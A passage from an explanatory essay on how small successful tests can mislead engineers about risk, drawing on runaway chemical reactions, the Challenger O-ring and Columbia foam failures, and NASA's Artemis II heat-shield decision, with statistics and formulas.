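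T2, Morton and Givaudan each completed a run of successful production batches before their accidents, but other companies had accidents on their first full-size batch. Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania built a 10-gallon pilot plant to make hydroxylamine, and its first full-size batch exploded in 1999, killing five people. MFG Chemical in Georgia made three batches of another chemical in a 30-gallon vessel before it filled a 4,000-gallon one with a different recipe in 2004. The reaction ran away and released a toxic cloud that sent 154 people to hospital. A successful first full-size batch shows that the process can run safely when the equipment works, but it gives little information about what will happen if a valve sticks or the cooling water stops.

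### The 2002 survey

The Morton explosion prompted a wider study. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) found 167 serious accidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them were fatal, killing 108 people in total. Runaway reactions accounted for 35 percent of the accidents, and mixing incompatible chemicals accounted for about as many. Over 90 percent involved hazards already described in the public literature.

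That last figure suggests that most of these companies needed only to look up what others had published, but few did. Companies in a separate survey generally did not use the available databases and computer tools for finding reactive hazards. T2 is a partial exception, because investigators found little published on how to make its product apart from the patents, and nothing specific on the reactive hazards. This made laboratory testing more important.

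The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considered the survey's totals almost certainly too low, because no agency collected reliable data. Like Sibly and Walker's list of bridge collapses, the survey cannot show how often scale-up succeeds. Only a quarter of the accidents took place in reaction vessels, and most of the rest were in storage tanks and other equipment. A later European Commission review of 90 runaway accidents lists scale-up among the causes but does not give a rate for it.

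More than half of the 167 accidents involved chemicals outside the federal process safety rules, which apply mainly to listed substances and to flammable ones above certain amounts. A list works poorly for reactive hazards because a substance such as sugar is harmless in a kitchen but dangerous in a sealed, heated reactor. In 2002 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency to extend their rules to reactive hazards that depend on the process. The rules did not cover T2's process in 2007 or Givaudan's in 2024, and in May 2026 the Board repeated its request to both agencies.

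## The Challenger O-rings

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and its crew of seven died. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had brought their crews home. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel booster rockets and burned into the shuttle's main fuel tank. There had been warnings, as in T2's early batches. The same kind of joint had come back with heat damage on seven of the 24 flights.

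NASA's contractor Morton Thiokol based the shuttle boosters on the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built. But the shuttle booster was the largest solid rocket motor yet made in the United States, and Thiokol had changed the joint. In the Titan, tightly fitted insulation kept most of the hot gas away from a single rubber sealing ring. The shuttle's joint had only putty in front of its rings. Thiokol had also lengthened the joint to fit a second ring, which made the joint bend more easily. In 1982, NASA justified continuing to fly by citing the Titan's success and describing its joint as "basically the same" (Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, *An Accident Rooted in History*, 1986).

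### How the joint sealed

Each booster was a stack of four steel-cased segments, which crews connected at the launch site with three field joints. In each joint, a tongue on the bottom edge of one segment fitted into a U-shaped slot on the top edge of the one below. Two O-rings, rubber rings 0.28 inches thick, sat in grooves inside the slot. At ignition, gas pressure pushed on putty in the joint, which compressed the air behind it, and the air forced the first ring into the gap between the metal surfaces. The second ring was a backup.

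The O-rings had to seal the joint quickly, because the gap was widening. The steel walls bulged under pressure more than the stiffer joint did, so the tongue and the inner wall of the slot bent away from each other. Thiokol had expected the pressure to close the gap, but a test in 1977 showed it opening. *The Cause of the Accident* (Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, 1986) estimates that the gap at the failed joint grew by up to 0.029 inches at the first ring and 0.017 at the second, almost all of it within 0.6 seconds.

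Cold rubber springs back slowly after being squeezed. In 1985 Thiokol compressed an O-ring between two metal plates and then moved the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. The test left out the gas pressure that did most of the sealing in flight, so it does not mean that every launch at 75°F should have leaked. But a ring that cannot follow the widening gap lets gas past before the pressure has pushed it into place.

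The fit of the joint mattered as well as the temperature. Segments grew slightly with reuse, and the gap at Challenger's failed joint averaged only about 0.004 inches before launch. This tight fit flattened the ring until it filled its groove, leaving no room for gas to get behind it and push it into place. In laboratory tests with this gap, rings sealed consistently only at 55°F or above, but with an initial gap of 0.020 inches they sealed in most tests even at 25°F. The Commission blamed a design that was too sensitive to several factors, including temperature, dimensions, reuse and the behaviour of the putty.

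### Damage on seven flights

The table lists the field-joint damage before the Challenger accident, with the calculated joint temperature at each launch. Erosion means hot gas had eaten away part of a ring, and blow-by means gas had leaked past one.

| Flight | Joint temperature | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F | Erosion, 0.053 inches deep | Nobody raised it at the next flight's readiness reviews |
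| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion | Reviewers accepted more erosion because a calculation capped it at 0.090 inches |
| 41-C, April 1984 | 63°F | Heat marks on a ring | Thiokol proposed a test programme in May and gave its final answer 15 months later |
| 41-D, August 1984 | 70°F | Erosion | Engineers took slight soot in another joint as proof that such leaks stop by themselves |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F | Erosion and blow-by in two joints, heat on a second ring | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
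| 61-A, October 1985 | 75°F | Blow-by in two joints | Nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 61-C, January 1986 | 58°F | Erosion | Engineers considered it within past experience |

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. Once it did, engineers at Thiokol and at Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, calculated how much damage a ring could take. Their analysis, which NASA called conservative, gave a worst possible erosion of 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, a margin of about 5 percent. In a later test, a ring sealed with 0.125 inches missing. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, compared that figure with the worst field-joint erosion in flight, 0.053 inches, and got a margin of about two and a half times.

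A conservative model predicts more damage than occurs, as far as anyone has checked it. The O-ring erosion model failed on flight 51-B in April 1985, in the joint that attaches the nozzle to the booster. The first ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and had never sealed, and gas had started to erode the second. The model assumed that the first ring seals and a narrow jet of gas then cuts into it. If the ring does not seal, gas flows around it and removes rubber much faster, so the limit of 0.090 inches did not apply.

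Mulloy responded with a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each of the next six flights before Challenger. NASA's top managers did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Marshall blamed the nozzle damage on a ring that had been out of position from the start. The pre-launch leak check had missed it, so Marshall raised the pressure used in that check. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joints was suspect too.

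The second O-ring, meant as a backup, was also in doubt. In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the field joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle, because the gap might open too far for the second ring to seal. Managers approved a waiver in March 1983 and often still treated the second ring as a working backup.

### Feynman on the safety factor

Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, argued against treating eroded rings as evidence of safety. In one experiment, engineers had found that a ring failed only when cut as deep as its radius. The erosion on flight 51-C was a third of the radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

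Feynman, a physicist, compared the O-rings to a bridge designed to carry three times its expected load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The crack means the design has failed in a way nobody understands, and the next crack could be deeper. The rings were not supposed to erode either, and the damage varied from flight to flight for unknown reasons. Feynman compared continuing to fly to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little reassurance about the next.

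He also criticised the formula used to predict erosion, which had the form

erosion = k × (heat)^0.58

where k is a constant. The estimate of heat came from reasonable physics, but the exponent 0.58 came from fitting a line to data on a similar material. Some of those data points lay at twice the fitted value and others at half of it. By that scatter alone, a prediction of one third of the radius could turn out to be two thirds. The formula also needed the strength of the gas jet, which depended on unpredictable holes in the putty. Engineers had adjusted other numbers until the model matched the erosion already seen, so its agreement with past flights gave little reason to trust it beyond them.

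NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that, at management's figure, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose one shuttle. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it just below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that rockets with crews were different.

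The shuttle's 24 successful flights before Challenger were too few to show whether the managers or the engineers were right about the risk. At the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of disaster on each flight, 24 successes in a row would happen about 79 percent of the time. At the managers' 1 in 100,000 they would be almost certain, so the record favored the managers' figure only slightly. By the 3/n rule, it was consistent with a loss rate as high as 1 in 8. The shuttle was eventually lost on two of its 135 flights, or 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

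Engineers at the main engines' manufacturer estimated the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 10,000, while those at Marshall estimated it at 1 in 300. Feynman found that standards had slackened for the engines as they had for the boosters. The original rule allowed an engine to run only half as long as two test engines had run without failure. But by 1986, engineers were allowing some turbine blades to run for 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time after which testers had first found cracks. He found no such decline in the shuttle's flight software, where a separate team tried to break each new version and treated any error as serious.

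### Temperature and the missing flights

On 27 January, forecasters expected an air temperature of about 26°F at launch the next morning. No shuttle had flown with joints colder than 53°F. Thiokol's engineers had been alarmed by flight 51-C, which left black soot between the two rings, and they recommended not launching below 53°F. NASA's managers objected during a teleconference that evening. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the engineers presented data that Thiokol had already used to justify earlier launches, and the blow-by on 61-A at 75°F seemed to contradict their argument. Thiokol's senior managers then conferred privately and reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* (1986) found that the officials who made the final launch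 decision did not know of the original recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition.

The air temperature was 36°F at launch. One table in the Commission's report lists the joint temperature as 31°F, while the Commission's analysis of the failed joint estimated 28°F, plus or minus 5 degrees, at the coldest point. Cameras recorded puffs of smoke from that joint less than a second after ignition.

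During the teleconference, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with damage, which ranged from 53 to 75°F with no obvious pattern. But all 17 flights without reported field-joint damage had launched at 66°F or above. When the Commission included every flight, it found damage on all four launched at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. The boosters from one of those 20 sank at sea and could not be inspected. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 23 inspected flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 250.

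The leak check before each launch was a rival explanation for the damage. Crews pumped air between the two rings, and in early 1984 NASA raised the standard pressure for field joints to 200 psi because putty could hide a leak at lower pressures. The higher pressure also made holes in the putty, through which hot gas could later reach the rings. Field joints showed damage on one of the first nine flights and, by the Commission's flight-by-flight table, on six of the next 15. All four cold flights were among those 15, so the effects of cold and pressure are hard to separate. But all four had damage, compared with two of the 11 warmer flights. The leak check probably contributed, but it does not explain that difference.

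The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley made the best-known analysis of these data in 1989. A University of Waterloo teaching sheet uses their introduction to illustrate the danger of judging a trend from part of the data. They used logistic regression, which fits a curve that keeps a probability between 0 and 1, to estimate how the chance of damage in each joint depends on temperature:

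ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156T

where p is the probability that a given field joint suffers heat damage and T is its temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The formula gives the following estimates for a shuttle with six field joints.

| Joint temperature | Chance of damage in each joint | Expected number of damaged joints |
|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 3% | 0.2 |
| 65°F | 8% | 0.5 |
| 53°F | 26% | 1.6 |
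| 31°F | 82% | 4.9 |

Damage to an O-ring did not always destroy the shuttle, which had survived it seven times. One analysis allowed for the other failures needed to cause a disaster and estimated at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have reduced this to about 2 percent, still two thousand times management's figure for the loss of a shuttle from any cause.

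The estimate for 31°F extrapolates 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, so Feynman's objection to the erosion formula applies to it too. It also depends heavily on 51-C. Without that flight, the same method gives about a 66 percent chance of damage per joint at 31°F instead of 82 percent, and the trend is no longer statistically significant. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the plate tests gave a physical reason for cold joints to leak.

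### Whether a chart could have stopped the launch

Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his books on displaying data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers had the right theory but presented it badly. They sent 13 charts, none of which plotted damage against temperature for every flight. Tufte drew one that did, and wrote that with such a chart "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger" in that cold. AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design* also says the chart would have saved the astronauts.

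Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied that the engineers could not have drawn it. Roger Boisjoly was one of the Thiokol engineers who opposed the launch, so he was defending his own conduct, but his evidence is specific. The engineers had calculated ring temperatures for only two flights, 51-C and 61-A. In September 1985 Boisjoly had listed launch temperatures among the data he needed to find the cause of the damage, but the engineers received none of that data.

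They also argued that Tufte had plotted the wrong thing. His chart scored all kinds of damage together, but the engineers feared blow-by most, because it meant that a ring had not sealed. The soot on 51-C was jet black and covered arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around two joints, while the soot on 61-A was light grey and covered arcs of 30 to 40 degrees. The engineers therefore saw 61-A as a milder case of the same problem rather than a counterexample. Tufte's critics also accused him of mixing air temperatures with ring temperatures. That charge is doubtful, at least for the damaged flights, which create the trend, because the Commission gives calculated joint temperatures for all of them.

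Robison and colleagues are persuasive about what the engineers could have shown that night. They concede that two flights are weak evidence for a trend, and four ground test firings with rings at 47 to 50°F had shown no leaks. This makes Tufte's claim that better design would have saved the crew hard to accept. But his criticism applies to NASA and Thiokol as organisations, which had a year after 51-C to assemble the temperatures. The Commission concluded that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the link with cold, and that neither organisation had done one.

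The engineers also did not need to show a trend, because they wanted to stay within the range of conditions in which the shuttle had flown. Robison and colleagues argue that NASA reversed the burden of proof by asking Thiokol to show that the launch was unsafe, when a readiness review should have required evidence that it was safe. Under the usual rule, a lack of data below 53°F would have been a reason to wait.

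### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why people who knew about the damage had kept approving flights. Her answer was normalization of deviance, the process by which an organisation comes to accept events as normal even though its own design rules had excluded them. In her account, engineers repeatedly found a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, analysed it, and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. Each decision followed the rules, rested on tests, and became a precedent for the next.

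The design of the field joints originally allowed no contact between hot gas and the O-rings. By March 1984 a certain depth of erosion was acceptable, and by 1985 reviewers were passing over damage that was "within the data base" of earlier flights. The standard for a normal flight had come to depend on the damage that previous flights had survived.

Vaughan rejected the Russian roulette comparison because a roulette player knows the gun is loaded, while the engineers and managers, she argued, sincerely believed they had shown the joint to be an acceptable risk. She also rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to meet the schedule. In her view, pressure to launch mattered mainly because it shaped what everyone considered reasonable.

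The difference from Feynman is smaller than it looks. He also wrote that officials "fooled themselves", and he accepted that managers might have sincerely believed their failure estimates. His comparison was about inferring from one safe flight that the next would be safe, which is equally bad reasoning whether or not the person knows the danger. The two accounts do differ on the remedy. If managers were gambling, NASA needed more honest ones, but if they were sincere, honest people could repeat the mistake, and NASA needed limits that a run of successful flights could not loosen.

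Participants' testimony supports Vaughan better for the years up to 1984 than for the last months before the accident, when some Thiokol engineers no longer saw the damage as normal. In July 1985, after the nozzle damage on 51-B, Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering that the accepted position had been "to fly without fear of failure" but had now changed. He warned of a catastrophe with loss of life. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the effort to fix the seals with the word "HELP!" He later told other members of the team that Thiokol should ship no more motors until the problem was solved, but the flights continued.

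By then the problem was partly one of authority and communication. In December 1985 a Thiokol manager, Brian Russell, recommended closing the unfixed O-ring problem in the tracking system. When the Commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the request, but the system listed the problem as closed five days before the launch. According to NASA's *The Challenger Accident*, the Commission found that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known of the hazard and failed to inform senior officials. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the readiness reviews for Challenger's last flight never mentioned the rings.

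## The Columbia foam strikes

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Sixteen days earlier, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. During the return, hot gas entered through the damage and melted the wing's aluminium structure from the inside. Foam had been coming off the tank since the first shuttle flight in 1981, but it had never caused a disaster in the 112 earlier missions.

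### From forbidden to accepted

The tank held liquid oxygen at −297°F and liquid hydrogen at −423°F. Without foam insulation, thick ice would have formed on its surface, broken off at launch and hit the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. But the foam could break off too. The fullest history of the problem is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The original design rules allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank, apart from material that normally wears away with heating. Because the designers expected only tiny fragments to reach the orbiter, they required its heat protection to withstand impacts of 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a one-gram paper clip after falling 80 centimetres.

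Debris struck Columbia on its first flight, in violation of the rule, and technicians had to replace more than 300 of its heat-resistant tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have struggled to clear it for launch had they known how much debris to expect. On later flights, the orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across. NASA had budgeted for tile repairs from the start, so it easily came to treat foam damage as a maintenance issue.

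After Challenger, NASA began to label problems that engineers had seen before, analysed and understood as "in-family", and these received less attention than "out-of-family" ones. A more serious problem could become an "accepted risk" if engineers understood the threat, could not eliminate it, and thought it unlikely to recur. Foam loss did not really fit the definition of "in-family" or "accepted risk", because it recurred constantly and nobody knew why it happened. Engineers suspected trapped gas and made small holes in the foam to let it out, but the Board's experiments suggested that other mechanisms might be at work.

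Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam shaped by hand over one of the fittings that joined the orbiter to the tank. The Board found seven flights on which this ramp had lost foam.

| Flight | Foam lost from the left ramp | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Repaired the orbiter and closed the problem |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Part of a hole 28 inches across | Made vent holes in nearby foam |
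| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | One office called it an accepted risk, another said it was not a safety issue |
| STS-52, October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Nobody noticed until 2003 |
| STS-62, March 1994 | 3 by 1 inches | Nobody noticed until 2003 |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 12 by 5 by 4 inches | Ordered a study, but did not wait for it before the next launch |
| STS-107, January 2003 | About 1,200 cubic inches | Judged that it did not threaten the flight |

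Five of the seven known losses of foam from the left ramp were on Columbia. The Board at first suspected that NASA had missed a trend, but concluded that Columbia probably had more recorded losses because its launches were photographed more often. The tank was photographed on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions, but on only 14 of Discovery's 30. Across the fleet, only 72 of the 113 flights had pictures good enough to show whether the left ramp was intact.

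The closest call came in December 1988, on STS-27R, when debris from a different source, the nose of a booster, hit Atlantis. On the second day the crew inspected the damage with a camera on the robotic arm, and the commander, Robert Gibson, later said the orbiter looked as if someone had blasted it with a shotgun. It landed with 707 dents and one tile missing. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate over an antenna, and Gibson thought that without the plate the heat might have burned through.

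This was a precursor of the Columbia accident, because debris had opened a path for heat through the orbiter's protection. NASA changed the booster material and closed the problem. The change addressed the source of that debris but left the orbiter just as vulnerable to debris from other sources. In 1992, something gouged the front edge of Atlantis's right wing on STS-45. NASA attributed the damage to "most likely orbital debris" and kept flying, although its safety office was still concerned two days before the next launch.

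### The October 2002 flight rationale

On STS-112, three months before Columbia's last launch, foam from the ramp hit a booster and left a gouge about 4 inches wide and 3 inches deep in its insulation. NASA's photographic analysts recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required managers to fix the problem or show it was safe before the next launch. Managers had classified every earlier ramp loss they knew of that way. This time they only asked the tank project to find the cause, and the deadline slipped until after Columbia's flight.

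On 31 October the tank project's manager, Jerry Smelser, presented the case for launching the next mission, STS-113. His slides cited 112 flights without serious damage from foam, an unchanged ramp design, experienced workers, and a probability of foam loss "no higher/no lower than previous flights". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the ramp's design had changed. The workers' experience was not reassuring, because foam applied by experienced workers had come off before. An unchanged probability was reassuring only if it had been low to begin with.

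The figure of 112 flights was also the wrong one to use. A flight on which the ramp stays intact gives no information about what its foam does to an orbiter. The relevant cases were those in which a large piece came off, and NASA knew of four. After n such events without a disaster, the highest chance of disaster per event that is still consistent with the record, at 95 percent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

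If n large pieces of foam have come off without destroying an orbiter, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the probability that the next one will is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n for large n and is 53 percent for n = 4. Four such pieces were therefore too few to rule out, at that confidence level, a better-than-even chance that the next would destroy the orbiter.

NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that foam would not come off the same area on the next flight, based on 61 flights since the previous known ramp loss. The office treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to shed foam, although nobody had ever seen the right one do so. One loss in 61 flights with two ramps each is 1 in 122, which is probably where the figure came from. The office also left out the three earlier known losses and counted flights without usable pictures as flights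 without foam loss.

The Board instead divided seven losses of ramp foam by the 72 flights with usable pictures and got about 10 percent. Leaving out Columbia's last flight gives 6 in 71, or 8 percent, so including the accident changes the estimate little. The chance of losing ramp foam on at least one of the next two flights was 19 percent at the Board's rate and 2 percent at NASA's.

Reviewers questioned Smelser's rationale and changed the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk". They thus acknowledged a threat, but nobody changed the tank. Linda Ham, who attended the review and later chaired the management team for Columbia's last mission, wrote during that mission that the rationale "was lousy then and still is". The Board thought the schedule appeared to have influenced the decision to keep launching. STS-113 was due to relieve a space station crew before the crew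 exceeded its 180-day limit in orbit, and NASA headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to a station milestone in February 2004.

The pattern was the normalization of deviance that Vaughan had described in the Challenger case. Thiokol's engineers had warned about the O-rings in increasingly alarmed memos, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no comparable written warnings about foam. Senior managers therefore could not have learned of the danger before launch simply by listening to dissenters.

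### Crater

The day after Columbia's launch, engineers reviewing film saw the foam hit the left wing. Boeing analysts worked through the holiday weekend and estimated that the piece measured either 20 by 20 by 2 inches or 20 by 16 by 6 inches and was moving at about 750 feet per second. They then used a program called Crater to predict how deep it had gone into the tiles. Its equation, which engineers had first developed in 1966 for tiny meteoroids, was

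p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 d ρ^0.27 (V − V₀)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) D^(1/6))

where p is the depth of penetration, L and d are the length and diameter of the projectile, and ρ is its density. V is the part of its velocity directed into the surface, and V₀ is the velocity it needs to break the tile's coating. S is the compressive strength of the tile, D is the tile's density, and 0.0195 is a constant fitted to experiments.

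Engineers had checked the Crater equation against tests with ice and foam. It had predicted more damage than they observed, so they regarded it as conservative. But the tests had used small projectiles fired at single tiles, because nobody expected larger debris to hit an orbiter. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the conditions for which Crater had been validated with those of the Columbia strike.

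| Quantity | Validated range | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 |
| Foam density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | About 1,200 cubic inches |

The foam's speed, density and shape were within the range tested, but its volume was 400 times the largest tested. The larger of Boeing's two initial estimates of the volume was 640 times the largest tested.

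If everything else stays the same, the depth predicted by the equation grows as L^0.45 × d^0.55, where L is the cylinder's length and d is its diameter. The largest test cylinder was 3 inches long and three-eighths of an inch across, while the one that represented Columbia's foam was 20 inches long and 6 inches across. The length is 6.7 times greater, which multiplies the depth by about 2.3, and the diameter is 16 times greater, which multiplies it by about 4.6. Together they multiply it by about 11, so if the test cylinder made a dent a tenth of an inch deep, the equation would predict a hole more than an inch deep for the larger one. No experiment had tested whether depth kept growing this way beyond the size of the test cylinders.

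Crater predicted that the foam had gone deeper than the full thickness of the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium beneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this because the equation did not account for a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile, and because it had overestimated the damage in tests with small projectiles. The first reason had some physical basis, but the second depended on the equation also overestimating the damage from a projectile with 400 times the volume, which nobody had tested.

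Calling the model conservative also made it almost useless as a warning. Because the engineers expected it to overstate damage, they discounted its prediction of severe damage, and they would have taken a prediction of shallow damage as proof of safety. The man who ran the model had used it only twice before and had doubts about applying it to such a large piece of foam, but he did not consult Boeing's more experienced analysts in California.

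The engineers recognised that they needed to know exactly where the foam had hit, and they wanted photographs of the wing in orbit. The Board counted three requests for pictures, and managers pursued none of them. Ham told her team that they could do little about any damage during the flight. The Board disagreed and described a rescue or repair that might have saved the crew.

The engineers were probably right that the tiles had survived. Southwest Research Institute's analysis in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003) found that foam crushes a tile only if its velocity perpendicular to the surface exceeds about 224 feet per second. Foam that strikes at 750 feet per second and an angle of 5 degrees, roughly the angle at the landing gear door, has a perpendicular velocity of only 65 feet per second. Investigators fired foam at tiles on a door at angles of 5 to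 13 degrees, and it caused at most small gouges. Fast spin could still have added enough velocity to cause damage in some orientations. Crater apparently overestimated the damage to the tiles, but the engineers had no good evidence of that when they dismissed its prediction.

### The wing edge

The fatal mistake concerned the front edge of the wing, which was made of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard, brittle, heat-resistant composite. Analysts estimated damage there with a separate formula similar to Crater. Engineers had calibrated that formula in 1984 by firing ice cylinders 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long at the material. They had intended it to help designers choose a panel thickness, not to assess damage during a mission.

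According to the formula, an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. Another team had calculated 15 possible foam strikes, of which twelve were on tiles and one was on the wing edge, at 21 degrees. This was above the limit, but the analysts judged that foam, being less dense than ice, would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. They had no test of foam on a panel to support this judgment, and some engineers were uncomfortable with it.

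The argument that the ice tests erred on the safe side because foam is less dense than ice did not account for size. Ice is about 24 times as dense as the foam, but Columbia's piece had more than 500 times the volume of the ice cylinder, so it weighed about 22 times as much. Weight alone does not determine the damage, because a soft, light object spreads its force over a larger area and a longer time, but the difference was a strong reason to doubt that the tests erred on the safe side. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, nobody fully explained the assumptions behind this analysis to the managers.

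After the accident, some people at NASA still doubted that foam could have broken a panel. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore took an active part in tests at Southwest Research Institute, where investigators fired blocks of the same kind of foam from a compressed-gas gun. They practised on fibreglass panels and then shot at a real panel that had flown 30 missions on Discovery. The shot left a 5.5-inch crack, which would probably not have let in enough hot gas to cause serious damage.

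In July 2003, investigators tested panel 8, the most likely site of the strike, using a panel that had flown 26 missions on Atlantis. The foam weighed 1.67 pounds and hit at 777 feet per second, at an angle of 25.1 degrees, which included an allowance for the foam's spin. It made a hole about 16 by 17 inches. The foam's velocity into the panel was about 330 feet per second, five times what it would have been at the landing gear door. The foam's energy was nearly 16,000 foot-pounds, more than two million times what the original design rules required the panels to withstand.

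The Board noted that the panels were far tougher than those rules required. Years of flights had given NASA some reason to think so, but it had never tested ramp foam against a wing edge to find the limit of that toughness.

### The Artemis heat shield

NASA faced a similar decision after Artemis I, the uncrewed test flight of its Orion capsule around the Moon in late 2022. Orion's heat shield has 186 blocks of Avcoat, a material that protects the capsule by charring and wearing away during re-entry. After the flight, inspectors found more than 100 places where charred material had broken off, some over an inch deep. NASA had already installed a nearly identical shield on the capsule for Artemis II, which was to carry four astronauts.

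NASA traced the damage to trapped gas. On its return, Orion dipped into the atmosphere, rose out of it and then came back in, a manoeuvre that extends the distance it can fly to its landing site. Between the two dips the outside heating fell, but heat already stored in the Avcoat kept producing gas. The char formed more slowly than usual and did not let the gas through, so pressure built up and cracked the char. Ground tests before the flight missed this because they used much higher heating rates, at which a porous char formed quickly and let the gas escape.

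The harsher test therefore revealed less, as with the Comet cabin section that de Havilland had strengthened by overloading it. Testing above the expected load, which engineers usually regard as conservative, is conservative only if a greater load always does more harm, and here the dangerous condition was milder heating.

NASA ran 121 further tests and reproduced the cracking in a facility that blasts samples with hot gas. It also found that the few patches of Avcoat on Artemis I that were porous before the flight had not cracked. An independent review led by Paul Hill, a former shuttle flight director, agreed about the cause. NASA kept the existing shield but planned a steeper return for Artemis II, so that the capsule would spend less time in the conditions that trapped gas. According to the Ars Technica article *It turns out that Orion’s much-maligned heat shield performed really well*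 (2026), this reduced the distance the capsule could fly after re-entry from 4,800 to 1,775 nautical miles, which leaves fewer options if the weather turns bad at the landing site.

NASA also tested what would happen if its explanation was wrong. Aerospace News reported that engineers assumed large sections of Avcoat were missing and exposed the structure underneath to intense heat for longer than it would face on Artemis II. They concluded that the capsule would stay intact and the crew would survive. Before Columbia, NASA had done nothing comparable for foam striking the wing edge.

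Some critics were not convinced. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on a NASA-appointed review team, called Orion's shield "a deviant heat shield" in a CNN story carried by AccuWeather, and said it was not the one NASA would want to give its astronauts. Another critic told Scientific American that NASA knew how to make a different shield but that replacing this one would have meant more delay. *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) reports that the agency's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, held a half-day review with outside experts in January 2026 and declared "full confidence" in the shield.

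The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* reported that two concerned former astronauts appeared to accept the plan after meeting with the engineers that month. But Zimmerman's *Former astronaut once again blasts NASA decision to fly Artemis-2 manned* reported that Charles Camarda, an engineer who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, said Isaacman's review, which he attended, had not eased his concerns at all. Francesco Panerai, a heat-protection researcher at the University of Illinois, thought the data showed that the shield could fly "within acceptable risks".

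Part of NASA's argument did resemble the foam rationale. The day before the crew's return, associate administrator Amit Kshatriya cited the Artemis I flight data as one reason for confidence, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry*. That flight had damaged the heat shield in a way nobody had predicted, but sensors had recorded temperatures inside the shield, and the cabin had stayed in the mid-70s Fahrenheit. NASA therefore had measurements of the margin as well as a safe landing. It also had a tested explanation of the damage, which it had never had for the foam.

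Artemis II landed safely on 10 April 2026. Lausson (2026), in *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes*, reports that NASA's detailed count was nine damaged areas on Orion's heat shield, compared with 103 on Artemis I. After the first inspections, NASA reported that the result matched its ground tests, and in October it confirmed that the shield had performed as expected (NASA, 2026).

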